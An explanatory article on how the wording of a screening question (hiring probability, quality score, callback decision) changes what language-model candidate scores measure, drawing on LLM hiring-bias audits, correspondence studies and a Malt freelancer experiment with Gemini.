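# How the wording of a hiring question changes what a language model's candidate scores measure

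## What is a language model asked when it scores a job candidate?

A large language model (LLM) is a computer program that produces text in reply to text. Employers and recruitment software companies use LLMs to screen job applications. The model reads an application and returns a score or a decision, which helps determine which applicants a recruiter looks at. Much of this happens inside applicant tracking systems, the software firms use to collect applications, build candidate profiles and move people through the stages of hiring. According to *Can AI Judge You?* (Roy, Majumdar and Deb, 2026), LLM-based tools add the ability to extract skills and employment histories from résumés and to assess candidates against qualifications that a recruiter has approved.

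New York City's Local Law 144 has required a bias audit of automated hiring tools since July 2023. In June 2026, a federal judge in California ruled that Workday, which makes screening software, must face claims that its algorithms discriminated against Black applicants, women and older workers. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2026) cites the case as one reason to test the models themselves. Researchers have run many such tests, but they have chosen different questions to ask the model. Some asked for the probability of hiring, some for a suitability score, and some for a yes or no.

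### From application to score

A prompt is the text that a person or program sends to a model. A screening prompt usually contains a job description, the candidate's résumé or profile, and an elicitation question, which tells the model what judgement to give about the candidate. In *Evaluating LLM Behavior in Hiring* (2026), Hoffmann, Jouffroy and colleagues at Malt, a European online marketplace for freelancers, had Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash assess web developers. Their prompt tells the model to act as an expert in matching freelancers with projects, gives it a profile and a client's project brief, and then instructs it to "Evaluate the probability of hiring (0-10 scale)". The model returns a number out of ten, where 2.5 means a 25% chance, and a justification of at most two sentences.

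In *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions*, Gaebler, Goel and colleagues (2024) wrote a longer prompt using real applications for teaching posts in a large Texas school district. As far as they know, the district uses no algorithm in hiring; they wanted to show how one might work. For each of 801 applicants, the model received the job requirements, the résumé and a transcript of a recorded interview. It had to summarise the applicant's strengths and weaknesses, rate professionalism, experience and fit from 1 to 5, and then give an overall hiring rating on the same scale. The main analysis used only the overall rating. Gaebler and colleagues asked for the rest because a model tends to give a better answer when it works in steps.

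Wording mattered less in older screening software. A supervised algorithm learns from past applications that people have rated and predicts how those people would rate a new applicant, so the choice of training data largely determines what it measures. Gaebler and colleagues point out that an LLM needs no such ratings, only a high-level description of the task. A few words in the prompt are often the main indication of whether the employer wants to know how good the applicant is or how likely the applicant is to be hired.

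### The basic terms

Suppose a hospital asks a language model about candidates for a nursing post. The target of its question is what it asks the model to judge. The hospital might want a quality score, which rates how well a candidate could do the job, regardless of whether the hospital offers it or the candidate accepts. Or it might want a hiring probability, which is the chance that the hospital offers the candidate the job and the candidate accepts.

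The answer format is the form of the reply, and it can change while the target stays the same. The hospital can ask about suitability by requesting a score from 0 to 100, a yes or no, a choice between two nurses, or a ranking of four. Roy and colleagues tested the same set of résumés in six formats, and Vohra and Ravikiran (2026) used three formats in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*.

A paraphrase is a rewording meant to keep the target the same. One of Vohra and Ravikiran's paraphrases changes "Rate its priority" in their basic instruction to "score its priority", which should not affect a nurse's chances. Other cases are less clear. Gaebler and colleagues made paraphrases by having GPT-4 translate their prompt into a foreign language and back, which turned "teacher" into "educator" and "fit" into "suitability". "Fit" can suggest getting on with the team, while "suitability" can suggest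 having the right qualifications, so the second change arguably altered the target slightly.

Prompts seldom specify how much each qualification should count, but an auditor can work out from the scores how much each one does count. For example, the auditor can take a set of nurse profiles, reduce the experience in each from five years to one, leave everything else unchanged, and record the average change in score. That change is the implicit weight of experience. If it is a drop of 2 points on a 10-point scale, and removing a certificate lowers the score by half a point, then losing the experience weighs four times as much as losing the certificate for that model and that question.

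Economists had a related method for studying human employers long before LLMs. In a correspondence study, researchers send employers matched fictitious applications that differ in one trait, then compare the callbacks, which are positive replies such as a phone call or an invitation to interview. In the best-known example, Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan answered job advertisements in Boston and Chicago with invented résumés under distinctively White or distinctively Black names. The résumés with White names received about 50% more callbacks, a gap of about 3.2 percentage points. Patrick Kline, Evan Rose and Christopher Walters later sent over 83,000 applications and found that employers contacted candidates with distinctively Black names 2.1 percentage points less often, as Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026) note in *Before a Human Reads the Name*.

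Gaebler and colleagues applied the method to LLMs. They made eight versions of each real teaching application, one for every combination of four racial groups and two genders, with matching names and pronouns. The models generally rated women moderately higher than men, and Black, Hispanic and Asian candidates moderately higher than White ones. Gao and colleagues followed the field experiments more closely. For each of about 6,000 entry-level US job postings, they created four pairs of candidates with the same education, employment history, age and gender but different names. Fourteen models each answered "yes" or "no" to offering a phone screen to the candidates in 24,024 pairs. The oldest model, OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo, favoured White names by 2.12 percentage points. Every model from 2024 or later showed either no clear gap or a gap of at most 3.01 points in favour of Black names.

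"Callback" means something different in an LLM audit than in a study of real employers. When a hospital phones a nurse, it acts for its own reasons, and the researcher only counts the calls. In an LLM audit, the researcher also writes the question, so the "callback" is a reply to that particular wording. A different wording might have produced a different reply.

Construct validity is the degree to which a score measures what it is said to measure. It is poor if the hospital reads a score as nursing skill when the score mostly reflects how polished the applicant's prose is. Gaebler and colleagues concede that it is hard to tell how far their ratings reflect qualifications. In an informal check, they found that the top-rated candidates generally had more experience and gave more polished interview answers. The difference in experience is reassuring, though the difference in polish is perhaps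 less so. Armstrong, Liu and colleagues (2024) checked GPT-3.5 more systematically before their own audit in *The Silicon Ceiling*. They paired a teacher's résumé with a software developer's job description, and the reverse, and confirmed that these mismatches scored lower than the proper matches. A score must pass this test to be useful, but passing doesn't show whether it measures a candidate's quality or the chance of being hired, since both should be lower when a biology teacher applies for a programming job.

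### What published audits asked

The table shows how six audits worded their questions. Hoffmann and colleagues queried the model in French but published the prompt in English. The entry for Roy and colleagues is their description of the answer format, not a line from a prompt.

| Audit | Wording | Target | Answer format | What the model reads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hoffmann and colleagues | "Evaluate the probability of hiring" | Chance of being hired | Score, 0–10, with a short justification | Freelancer profile, project brief |
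| Gaebler and colleagues | "Whether the candidate should be hired" | Hiring recommendation, also described as overall quality | Rating, 1–5 | Job description, résumé, interview transcript |
| Gao and colleagues | "decide whether to advance this candidate to a callback (phone screen)" | Decision to hold a phone screen | Yes or no | Firm, job title, location and date of posting; candidate profile |
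| Vohra and Ravikiran, rating | "Rate its priority" | Priority | Rating, 1–5 | One application |
| Vohra and Ravikiran, decision | "Decide whether to" shortlist it | Decision to shortlist | 1 for yes, 0 for no | One application |
| Vohra and Ravikiran, ranking | "Assign each a priority rank" | Priority relative to others | Ranks 1–4, ties allowed | Four applications |
| Roy and colleagues, scalar format | "Suitability score, 0-100" | Suitability | Score, 0–100 | Job description, résumé |
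| Armstrong and colleagues, rating | "rate the resume with a score between 1 and 100" | Overall rating for the job | Score, 1–100 | Job description, résumé |
| Armstrong and colleagues, interview | "how likely you would invite the candidate for an interview" | Willingness to interview | Score, 1–100 | Job description, résumé |
| Armstrong and colleagues, hiring | As above, with "hire the candidate" | Willingness to hire | Score, 1–100 | Job description, résumé |

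The teaching audit uses one score for several judgments. Its base prompt, which Gaebler and colleagues print in their *Supplemental Material for “Auditing large language models for race & gender disparities”*, first describes the score as a rating of the applicant's "overall quality as a candidate" and then as a rating of whether the district should hire the person. The scale runs from "Definitely would not hire" to "Definitely would hire". The score therefore combines how good the applicant is, what the district should do and what the rater would do. These judgments will agree for most applicants, but they may differ for an excellent teacher whom the district has no good reason to hire just now.

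Armstrong and colleagues ask how likely "you" would be to hire the candidate. This puts the model in the role of the employer, and the candidate's own wishes have no obvious bearing on the answer. The freelancer study by Hoffmann and colleagues uses the phrase "probability of hiring", which doesn't say who decides. It could refer only to the client's choice, or to the client and freelancer ending up working together, which also requires the freelancer's consent. Hoffmann and colleagues raise this possibility but did not test it. "Priority" is even vaguer. Vohra and Ravikiran use the same rating instruction for job applications, loan applications and emergency patients, and it doesn't mention a job. These distinctions come from reading the English, and whether a model responds to them would have to be tested.

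### Why the rows cannot simply be compared

The first obstacle is that the scales differ. A 7 out of 10 for the probability of hiring and a 4 out of 5 for a hiring recommendation have no common unit, and neither becomes a yes or no until someone picks a cut-off. That choice can change an audit's result. Gaebler and colleagues calculated impact ratios (one group's selection rate divided by another's) for the real applicants in their pool, using three different cut-offs on the 1–5 rating. When only a 5 counted as selection, Black and Hispanic applicants were selected at higher rates than White applicants. With a cut-off of 4 the order reversed, and with a cut-off of 3 the rates were nearly equal. All three results came from the same scores, though the estimates are imprecise. The appropriate cut-off also varies by model. Roy and colleagues found that the one that best matched a model's own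 shortlisting decisions ranged from 53 to 73 out of 100 across four models.

Converting the audits' results to a common unit would not make them comparable, because the audits differ in so much besides the question. Gaebler and colleagues asked GPT-3.5 for a 1–5 hiring recommendation and found that it rated Black candidates above White ones. Gao and colleagues asked it a yes-or-no question about a phone screen and found that it favoured White names. These results don't show that the two questions bring out opposite biases, because the first team had the model read full teaching applications with interview transcripts, while the second gave it little more than a job title and a short profile. The teams also used different names, different jobs and apparently different releases of the model. Gao and colleagues date theirs to May 2023, while the other team's carries the version number 0125.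 The release could matter a good deal, because Gaebler, Goel and colleagues (2025), in the published version of the teaching study, *Auditing large language models for race & gender disparities*, suspect that the disparities come from developers' efforts to correct bias after the initial training, and such efforts may change from one release to the next.

The same difficulty affects the literature as a whole. Vohra and Ravikiran observe that hiring audits differ in models, candidate materials, identity cues and measures all at once, so comparing them cannot isolate the effect of any one choice. Keita and colleagues add that when two studies disagree, the cause may lie in the models or in the outputs the researchers asked for. The table shows that auditors have asked for different things, but not how those differences affected the results.

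To find out whether new wording changes only how a model uses the scale or also how much each criterion counts, an auditor has to put two questions about the same candidates to the same model. Suppose a hospital asks first for a quality score and then for a hiring probability, and every nurse's score drops by one point out of ten. This is a scale shift, because the relative weights of the criteria stay the same, and the hospital can lower its cut-off by a point and interview the same people. Now suppose instead that scores drop by three points for the third of the nurses who live far away and stay the same for the others. The average again falls by one point, but this is a criteria shift, because distance now counts for more and different people get interviews. Comparing average scores would not distinguish the two cases.

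## What does a hiring probability contain that a quality score does not?

A hiring probability depends on whether the hospital offers the job and whether the nurse accepts it, so a very good candidate may still not be hired. Some nurses, for example, turn a job down because the journey to work is long. Distance could therefore count when the hospital asks for a hiring probability but not when it asks for a quality score, since a long journey doesn't make anyone a worse nurse.

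### Two decisions

The chance that two events both happen is the chance of the first, multiplied by the chance of the second in cases where the first has happened. For an offer and its acceptance, this gives:

P(hired) = P(offer) × P(accepts, given an offer)

The last term is the acceptance probability. Because it is the probability of accepting "given an offer", the formula holds whether or not the two decisions are related. For example, outstanding nurses may be more likely than others to get an offer but less likely to accept it if several hospitals want to hire them.

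Two nurses apply for a job at a hospital. Nurse A is the stronger candidate and would get an offer with probability 0.8. But A is happy in a senior post across town and would accept an offer with probability 0.3. Nurse B is competent but less experienced, and would get an offer with probability 0.5. B has wanted to work at this hospital for years and would accept an offer with probability 0.8.

A: 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.24

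B: 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.40

A quality score would rank A first, while the hiring probability ranks B first. Both rankings are correct because they answer different questions. A's acceptance probability would have to rise to 0.5 for the two candidates to have equal hiring probabilities.

Acceptance changes the order here only because the two nurses differ in how likely they are to accept. If both would accept with probability 0.6, A's hiring probability would be 0.48 and B's 0.30. These are their offer probabilities, 0.8 and 0.5, multiplied by 0.6, so A would still rank above B.

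It becomes a criteria shift when acceptance depends on something in the application. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum:

log P(hired) = log P(offer) + log P(accepts, given an offer)

An attribute's proportional effect on the hiring probability is its effect on the chance of an offer multiplied by its effect on the chance of acceptance. If living far away doesn't change the chance of an offer but halves the chance of acceptance, it halves the hiring probability, even though its weight in a quality score is zero. The two effects can also oppose each other. If a specialist qualification raises a nurse's chance of an offer by 20% and lowers the chance of acceptance by 20%, the hiring probability falls by 4%, so a qualification that makes someone a better nurse appears to count slightly against them.

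This arithmetic applies to a correct hiring probability. Experiments are needed to determine whether a language model's scores contain the same mixture when Hoffmann and colleagues ask it for a "probability of hiring".

### What goes into an offer

Even if every candidate were certain to accept, a hiring probability would differ from a quality score because employers also consider other factors, such as price, when they make offers. A client on a freelance marketplace may think one developer is better but choose another who charges half as much.

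A hiring probability also depends on the competition. A nurse is equally skilled whether five people apply or two hundred, but is less likely to get an offer when two hundred do. *Hiring as Exploration* (Li, Raymond and Bergman, 2020) studied a Fortune 500 company that received about 200 applications per opening for jobs in fields such as consulting and data science. Its recruiters rejected 95% of applicants on a first reading of their résumés, and 90% of the interviews that followed did not lead to a hire. Most applicants therefore had a low hiring probability, though many were presumably good at their work.

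A hiring probability also reflects the employer's habits. At the same company, a hiring team graded the remaining candidates on technical skills, communication and "cultural fit" before voting on an offer. Judgments of cultural fit can include preferences unrelated to ability. Li and colleagues cite Lauren Rivera's ethnographic study of elite professional firms, which found that recruiters favoured applicants who shared their hobbies. One recruiter said they loved anyone who played squash. Whether an applicant plays squash would therefore help predict that recruiter's decisions, but it should not count in a measure of ability.

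Discrimination affects the hiring probability in the same way. If an employer favours White names, as in the correspondence studies, an accurate hiring probability is lower for a Black applicant than for an equally good White one, whereas a quality score with the same gap would be inaccurate. So an auditor who finds a racial gap in a model's scores needs to know whether they estimate hiring probability or quality before deciding what kind of fault it is. The harm may be much the same in either case, because an employer who picks interviewees using accurate hiring probabilities that reflect past discrimination will continue to discriminate.

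Li and colleagues train algorithms on the company's past offers and hires, and acknowledge that both depend on managers' discretion and may carry managers' biases. Performance reviews would have the same weakness. The researchers therefore treat the company's choices as evidence of what the company wants, and don't claim to measure objectively how good anyone is.

### Callbacks and the risk of refusal

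Economists ran into the acceptance problem when they studied human employers. Kessler, Low and Sullivan (2019), in *Incentivized Resume Rating*, argue that a callback can reflect both how much the employer wants the candidate and how likely the employer thinks the candidate is to accept. Interviews take staff time, and an offer to someone who declines can delay an offer to someone else, so an employer who expects a refusal may not call.

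If the best candidates also have the best alternatives, an employer may put the most effort into candidates who are good but not outstanding, so callbacks may not always rise with quality. The earlier example could include a nurse C, whom the hospital would almost certainly want (0.95) but who would almost certainly refuse an offer (0.1 probability of accepting). C's hiring probability would be under 0.1, well below those of A and B.

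Kessler and colleagues think this may explain a puzzle in the correspondence studies. Several of these found that employers call back unemployed applicants more often than employed ones, yet employers also dislike long spells of unemployment. If a callback measured only interest, employers would seem to count both a current job and a long time without one against applicants. The findings make more sense if employers expect people with jobs to be harder to attract. The callbacks fit this hypothesis but cannot confirm it, because they don't record what the employers expected.

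Overqualified applicants raise a similar issue. When Bertrand and Mullainathan wrote the stronger résumés for their experiment, they kept the improvements small so that employers would be less likely to see the applicants as overqualified. In a later résumé experiment, Natasha Quadlin varied applicants' grades. Kessler and colleagues calculated that the callback rate was 3.5 percentage points higher for applicants with a grade point average of 3.21–3.59 than for those with 2.84–3.20. The rate fell in the next band up. Women with very high grades received fewer callbacks than women with lower grades.

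Kessler and colleagues suggest that employers may have expected other firms to hire these women. But an employer who disliked high-achieving women would have acted the same way. To distinguish the two explanations, a study has to ask employers separately how interested they are in a candidate and how likely they think she is to accept an offer.

Employers can still be found to have discriminated. As Kessler and colleagues point out, if two groups of matched applicants get different callback rates, the employers have treated them differently, whatever the motive. But the callbacks can't show that the employers found one group less attractive. Randomly assigning the names doesn't solve this, because a name can change both an employer's interest in an applicant and the employer's guess about whether the applicant would accept an offer.

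### Asking employers both questions

Kessler and colleagues did ask separately. They recruited 72 employers through the careers office at the University of Pennsylvania, all looking to hire graduating students in 2016–17, and had each rate 40 résumés. The employers knew the candidates were invented, but they had a reason to rate them carefully because the researchers used each employer's ratings to choose ten real students and sent the employer their résumés. The invented résumés varied at random in grades, degree subject, work experience and skills, and in names that suggested race and gender.

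For each résumé, the employers answered two questions on a scale from 1 to 10. One was "How interested would you be in hiring" the named candidate, and the instructions told employers to assume the candidate would accept an offer. The other was how likely the candidate would be "to accept a job with your organization", and the instructions told employers to assume they had made an offer.

The second question therefore asks for the acceptance probability, but on a rating scale rather than as a percentage. The first comes closer to measuring quality because it removes the candidate's decision from the answer. It still isn't quite a quality score, since an employer can recognise an excellent historian and have no interest in hiring one. An auditor could use the first question's instruction to test a language model.

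The table shows how much some résumé details changed the two ratings on average. The estimates account for some employers giving higher ratings than others.

| Difference between résumés | Interest in hiring | Likelihood of accepting |
|---|---|---|
| Grade point average one point higher | +2.20 | +0.73 |
| Internship at a prestigious firm, not an ordinary one | +0.90 | +0.66 |
| Second internship added | +0.47 | +0.39 |
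| White woman's name, not a White man's | −0.16 | −0.26 |

Better grades and internships made employers more interested in a candidate and also made them think the candidate was more likely to accept. Kessler and colleagues take this to mean that the employers believed a strong candidate would suit their firm, and that this outweighed the danger of competing offers. For these employers, the two parts of the hiring probability mostly rose together, so the reversal between nurses A and B can happen but doesn't always.

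However, they didn't rise in the same proportions. A prestigious internship raised interest ratings as much as 0.41 of a grade point did, but it raised acceptance ratings as much as about 0.9 of a grade point (the second figure in the table divided by the first). The acceptance estimates are less precise, but the difference is probably too large to be chance. The weight of an internship relative to grades roughly doubled when the question changed, which is a criteria shift in human raters.

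Kessler and colleagues also compared candidates who interested an employer equally. Among these, the acceptance rating fell as grades rose. Employers may have expected candidates with higher grades to get better offers, or candidates with lower grades to be more eager to come. Suppose a children's hospital is equally keen on two nurses, one with top marks and no particular interest in children, and the other with ordinary marks and years of experience on children's wards. The second nurse's experience makes up for the lower marks, and it may also lead the hospital to expect the nurse to accept. If candidates with lower grades tend to appeal to employers because they are a good match, the acceptance rating will fall as grades rise even if nobody is worrying about rival offers.

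On average, the employers showed no clear difference in their interest in hiring White women and White men, but they rated White women less likely to accept a job. The gap was about a quarter of a point on the ten-point scale, and it remained when Kessler and colleagues held interest constant. The acceptance estimates for non-White men and women were also lower than those for White men, but less certain. Among employers recruiting in science, engineering and mathematics, the acceptance gap for White women was larger, at nearly 0.6 of a point, and these employers also reported less interest in hiring them.

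Kessler and colleagues describe this as a possible new channel for discrimination. An employer could like a woman's résumé as much as a man's and still call her less often because they believe she would decline an offer. The researchers suggest two reasons an employer might believe this. Firms' efforts to diversify might mean that good female candidates have many offers, or the employer might think that women would not fit in at the firm and would sense this. The experiment can't distinguish between these reasons. It also can't show whether the belief is true, because the candidates are invented and can't accept or refuse offers.

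The rest of the results also call for caution. Employers answered both questions at the bottom of the same résumé, so a good impression may have carried over from one answer to the other. This could explain part of the positive link between grades and acceptance. The employers were also unusual because they recruited at an elite university and most said they wanted a more diverse staff.

A replication at the University of Pittsburgh gave much weaker results. An extra grade point raised employers' interest by only 0.27, compared with 2.20 at Pennsylvania, and the employers showed no sign of responding to race or gender. Kessler and colleagues attribute this to their own design, because many Pittsburgh employers wanted a specific degree, such as civil engineering, but saw résumés without it. A third of the résumés got the lowest possible interest rating. Among second-round candidates with a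 suitable degree, the effect of a grade point rose to 0.94. The Pittsburgh results are therefore only weak evidence against the original findings, though they don't confirm them.

### Predicting hires and predicting offers

The employers in these studies gave opinions about whether candidates would accept an offer. Li and colleagues used outcome records from real applications to train one set of algorithms to predict hires and another to predict offers.

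Their data cover 88,666 applications between January 2016 and April 2019. They call an applicant high in quality if the company would make an offer after an interview and the applicant would accept it. Quality in this sense is the probability that an applicant would be hired if interviewed. They chose this definition because companies buy screening algorithms to fill vacancies.

Li and colleagues built two kinds of algorithm to decide whom to interview. A supervised algorithm, trained on the company's past hires, picked the new applicants with the highest predicted chance of being hired. An exploratory algorithm also gave a bonus to applicants whose backgrounds were rare in the data, because it could learn more from their outcomes. About 10% of the applicants whom human recruiters chose to interview were hired. Li and colleagues estimate that the figure would have been 32% for the supervised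 algorithm's choices and 27% for the exploratory algorithm's.

Those gains could have come from identifying applicants the company would want to hire, or from identifying those who would accept an offer. Li and colleagues therefore trained new versions of both algorithms to predict whether an applicant would receive an offer, whether or not they accepted it. These versions also outperformed the recruiters, measured by the share of interviewees who received an offer. So the original algorithms' advantage is unlikely to have come only from predicting acceptance.

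Changing the target from hires to offers changed the make-up of the interview pool. Black and Hispanic applicants were 9.4% of those the recruiters interviewed. The supervised algorithm lowered this to 4.2% when it predicted hires and to under 2% when it predicted offers. The exploratory algorithm raised it to 24.3% when it predicted hires and to about 15% when it predicted offers. Li and colleagues describe the two sets of results as similar, and in both the supervised algorithm reduces diversity and the exploratory one increases it, but the shares differ quite a lot. Perhaps Black and Hispanic applicants accepted offers more often, which would have helped them when the algorithms predicted hires. The shares alone can't establish that, because the offer and hire versions of each algorithm also kept learning from different outcomes.

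Li and colleagues looked at borderline applicants to this company, who got an interview only because their résumé happened to go to a lenient reviewer. Depending on the algorithm's score, around 11–18% of them received an offer and around 6–9% were hired, so roughly half the offers did not lead to a hire. If the chance of acceptance varied much between candidates, it could easily change their ranking.

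A prediction of offers might be closer to quality than a prediction of hires, because it leaves out the candidate's decision. Li and colleagues found limited, mixed evidence on this. Among workers with performance ratings, those with higher offer scores from the supervised algorithm were more likely to get the top rating. The link with the hire score was about half as strong and could have been due to chance. For promotions, however, the exploratory algorithm's hire score predicted success and its offer score did not. These results can't settle the question, because only 180 workers had usable ratings and 233 had promotion records, and all of them had already passed the company's selection.

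### When acceptance belongs in the score

An employer may have good reasons to want a score that includes the chance that a candidate would accept an offer. Interviews take skilled staff away from other work, and recruiters are short of time even before that stage. Li and colleagues cite a study in which recruiters spent a median of 31 seconds on each résumé. A hospital that can interview only five nurses for an urgent vacancy would have little use for a list of the five best nurses in the region if all of them were happy in their current jobs.

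How much the chance of acceptance should count depends on what the hospital would lose if a nurse refused. If it would lose nothing by making nurse A an offer, and B would wait, it should try A first, even if A is unlikely to accept. If it can pursue only one of them, it should consider both the probability of hiring each nurse and how much each would be worth. The formal model that Li and colleagues use assumes that every hire is worth the same to the company, less the cost of the interview. On that assumption, the hospital should pursue B, because B's hiring probability is 0.40 and A's is 0.24. But A becomes the better choice if A would be worth more than about 1.7 times as much to the hospital as B (0.40 divided by 0.24 is 1.67). The hospital can't make this calculation from the hiring probability or the quality score alone.

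Predicting willingness is most useful when recruiters search for people who haven't applied, since these people, unlike applicants, haven't shown any interest in the job and may have none. *Towards Deep and Representation Learning for Talent Search at LinkedIn* (Ramanath, Inan and colleagues, 2018) describes a search tool that LinkedIn sells for this purpose. The system first used the recruiter's criteria, such as job title and skills, to narrow more than 500 million members to a few thousand. It then ranked these by the likelihood that a person would be a good fit and would also be willing to accept a message from the recruiter.

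The ranking models learned to predict accepted messages, meaning positive replies from candidates. An accepted message requires interest on both sides, because the recruiter has to write and the candidate has to respond. LinkedIn's main business measure for the product also counted accepted messages. In a three-week test in 2017, a newer type of ranking model raised the share of the top 25 candidates who received and accepted a message by 7.4%.

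In 2025, LinkedIn's candidate recommendations still took account of both the match and the likelihood that the candidate would respond to a message, according to *A Scalable and Efficient Signal Integration System for Job Matching* (Liu, Shen and colleagues, 2025). The new system described in the paper combined a language model's reading of profiles and job postings with data on members' connections and activity, and it increased accepted messages by 3.0% in an eight-week test. Neither this test nor the 2017 one shows how much predicting willingness contributed, because both compared one way of building the system with another.

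A positive reply to a recruiter's message also doesn't mean the candidate will accept a job, since someone may well be willing to talk but not to change jobs. The full probability of hiring someone through such a search would be the product of the probabilities that the recruiter writes, that the candidate replies, that an offer follows, and that the candidate accepts it.

Combining fit and willingness in one score makes it harder to audit. In *An External Fairness Evaluation of LinkedIn Talent Search*, Behzad, Devic and colleagues audited the search tool without LinkedIn's help and found minority groups under-represented near the top of many result lists. They explain that the ranking score combines estimates of whether someone is qualified and whether they will respond, though they warn that the published descriptions are several years old and the system may have changed. An outsider who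 sees only the final order can't easily tell whether a group ranks lower because the system rates its members as less qualified or as less likely to reply.

A hiring tool can report a candidate's likely interest in a job separately from their fit. LinkedIn, for example, has offered a feature called "Likelihood of Interest", which, according to Social Media Today, marks candidates whose interest is likely to be high or moderate. A recruiter who sees this label beside a separate judgement of fit can still decide to write to an excellent candidate whose interest seems low.

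The feature draws on signals such as whether people have said they are open to work, whether they have accepted recruiters' messages and whether their employer has recently laid off staff. A language model that has only a résumé and a job description lacks most of this information. Those documents may show that a candidate lives far away or would be taking a step down, but otherwise the model has little to use except generalisations about people of that kind. The employers in the Pennsylvania study also had only résumés, and they marked White women down. The hospital can find out more reliably by ringing nurse A and asking.

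## What did a study that asked for hiring probability find?

Hoffmann and colleagues suggested that the scores in their own study of freelancers on Malt might partly reflect the language model's guesses, even from little evidence, about whether a candidate would accept the job. They presented the study at a workshop in September 2025 and posted it online again in January 2026. They call it an early-stage position paper, though it draws on more than half a million replies from the model. Their results show how much each part of a profile raised or lowered the "probability of hiring", which gives some indication of whether expected acceptance affected the scores.

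### How the experiment worked

The main experiment concerned full-stack developers in France, who program both the visible part of a website and the servers behind it. Hoffmann and colleagues wrote 16 project briefs. In each, the client offered €400 a day for six months and wanted someone with at least five years of experience who knew Node.js, a tool for running JavaScript code on servers. The briefs covered every combination of four details with two options each: the recruiter's gender, the size of the company, whether it allowed remote work, and whether the job was full-time.

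The freelancers were invented too, with details typical of real Malt profiles. Each had one, five or nine years of experience and asked for between €300 and €500 a day. Some knew Node.js, some knew NestJS (a close substitute) and some knew Angular (further from what the client wanted). The profiles also varied in education, past employers, preferred working arrangements and reputation on the platform, which ranged from no completed projects to five projects with top ratings and a badge. First names suggested a European man, a European woman or an Arab man. The researchers left out Arabic women's names because they are very rare among Malt's developers.

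This is a full factorial design, which uses every combination of the chosen values. On the real platform, experienced developers presumably charge more, so it would be hard to tell whether a client was reacting to the experience or the price. In the experiment, a beginner is as likely to ask for €500 as for €300. Some of the resulting freelancers are unusual, and Hoffmann and colleagues accept that their pool doesn't resemble the real market.

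The paper reports 10,800 profiles, which makes 172,800 pairs when each profile is paired with each brief. The values it lists would give 21,600 profiles, and the paper doesn't explain the difference. This probably matters little for the average weights if the profiles used were still balanced.

Gemini 2.0 Flash scored each pair three times, and the analysis uses the average. The researchers set the model's temperature, which controls the randomness of its replies, to zero. Only 2.48% of pairs got different scores on different runs, and never by more than one point, so random variation does not explain the results. But the wording was the same in every run, so this consistency does not show how the model would score the pairs if asked a different question.

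The prompt named no criteria and didn't mention fairness, because Hoffmann and colleagues wanted to see the model's default behaviour. Like Gaebler and colleagues, they asked for some reasoning partly to improve the answers. However, the required format put the score first, and a language model writes its reply in order, so the justification can't have influenced the score. The justifications are useful clues, but they may not describe what produced the score.

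### What raised and lowered the scores

To find the implicit weights, Hoffmann and colleagues used linear regression, which looks for the weighted sum of attributes that best matches the scores. In simplified form, their equation is:

score = α + β₁x₁ + β₂x₂ + … + ε

Here α is the score of a reference candidate. Each x records one way a freelancer differs from that candidate, each β is the number of points that difference adds to or subtracts from the score, and ε is the part of the score that the other terms don't explain. The reference candidate is a European man with a master's degree, the right skills and experience, a rate of €400, a strong reputation and no conflict over working arrangements. He has also worked for a large company in the client's industry.

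| Difference from the reference candidate | Change in score (out of 10) |
|---|---|
| One year of experience | −2.25 |
| No reputation on the platform | −1.2 |
| Distant skills (Angular) | −0.7 |
| Similar skills (NestJS) | −0.3 |
| One completed project | −0.56 |
| Rate above or below €400 | −0.3 to −0.6 |
| Prefers remote work when the client requires presence on site | −0.5 |
| Prefers part-time work when the job is full-time | −0.09, not statistically significant |
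| Bachelor's degree | −0.06 |
| Nine years of experience | +0.07 |
| European woman's name | +0.002, not statistically significant |
| Arab man's name | +0.001, not statistically significant |

The paper prints one sample profile, for a developer called Marie who has a year of experience, knows NestJS, has completed one project and asks for €450 a day. Percentages elsewhere imply that the reference candidate scored about 8.4. Marie loses 2.25 points for experience, 0.3 for skills, 0.56 for reputation and at least 0.3 for her rate, so she should score about 5.

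Gemini mostly behaved as if it were adding and subtracting points for each attribute. The regression's weighted sum of attributes accounted for 90% of the variation in scores (R² = 0.90). A random forest, which can also detect attributes working in combination, did only slightly better on the same data, with an R² of 0.93.

Each weight depends on how large a change was tested. Going from five years of experience to one is a large drop, while the change to Angular is smaller because Angular developers still work with JavaScript. A developer who had never used JavaScript would presumably have lost much more than 0.7 points. The weights therefore don't show that experience affects Gemini's scores three times as much as skills in general.

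Hoffmann and colleagues repeated the experiment with writers of search-optimized web content. The weighted sum again fitted well, with an R² of 0.865, but skills counted for much more than for developers, possibly because the skill differences were larger. The least suitable writers offered only proofreading. Women's names lowered scores on average, and Arab men's names raised them slightly. So the near-zero averages for developers' names may not hold in other occupations, even with the same model and question.

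### Small differences between groups

An average of zero can hide differences that cancel out, so Hoffmann and colleagues checked whether an attribute lowered some groups' scores more than others'. Among candidates who matched the brief perfectly, those with Arab men's names scored 0.026 points lower than those with European men's names. They lost 0.071 points less for inexperience but 0.068 points more for having no reputation on the platform. Inexperience lowered women's scores less than men's, while low rates lowered them more.

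The paper concludes that the model "applies fundamentally different evaluation criteria" to different groups. That seems too strong for effects this small. Inexperience lowered scores by about 2.25 points for European men and about 2.18 for Arab men, which is nearly the same penalty. The paper also concludes that minority candidates are penalized more for weak reputations and partly matching skills. The figures for Arab men support the claim about reputation, but the model treated their skill mismatches slightly more leniently.

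Differences this small could still change the order of two nearly equal candidates. Hoffmann and colleagues make the more practical point that such differences are also a reason for auditors to look beyond average gaps.

### Did the model consider acceptance?

In discussing their method's limits, Hoffmann and colleagues write that "prompting for hiring probability may prime the model toward specific evaluation criteria". They name "quality score" and "fit assessment" as alternatives. They add that their wording could lead the model to consider things other than the client's preferences, such as "the freelancer's likelihood of accepting the project".

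The study did not compare its wording with either alternative, so the caveat about the prompt is a suspicion that this experiment cannot confirm. The study borrows much of its method from Kessler and colleagues, who told employers to assume the candidate would accept an offer when rating their interest in hiring them. The Malt prompt did not give Gemini that instruction.

The weights can at least show whether the suspicion is plausible, and some of them fit it well. A developer who prefers to work from home may turn down an office job, which would lower the score if it reflected the chance of acceptance. But a client who needs someone in the office may also turn down that developer, so the score would also be lower if it reflected only the client's wishes. High rates are just as ambiguous, because someone who usually charges €500 may refuse €400, or the client may refuse to pay €500.

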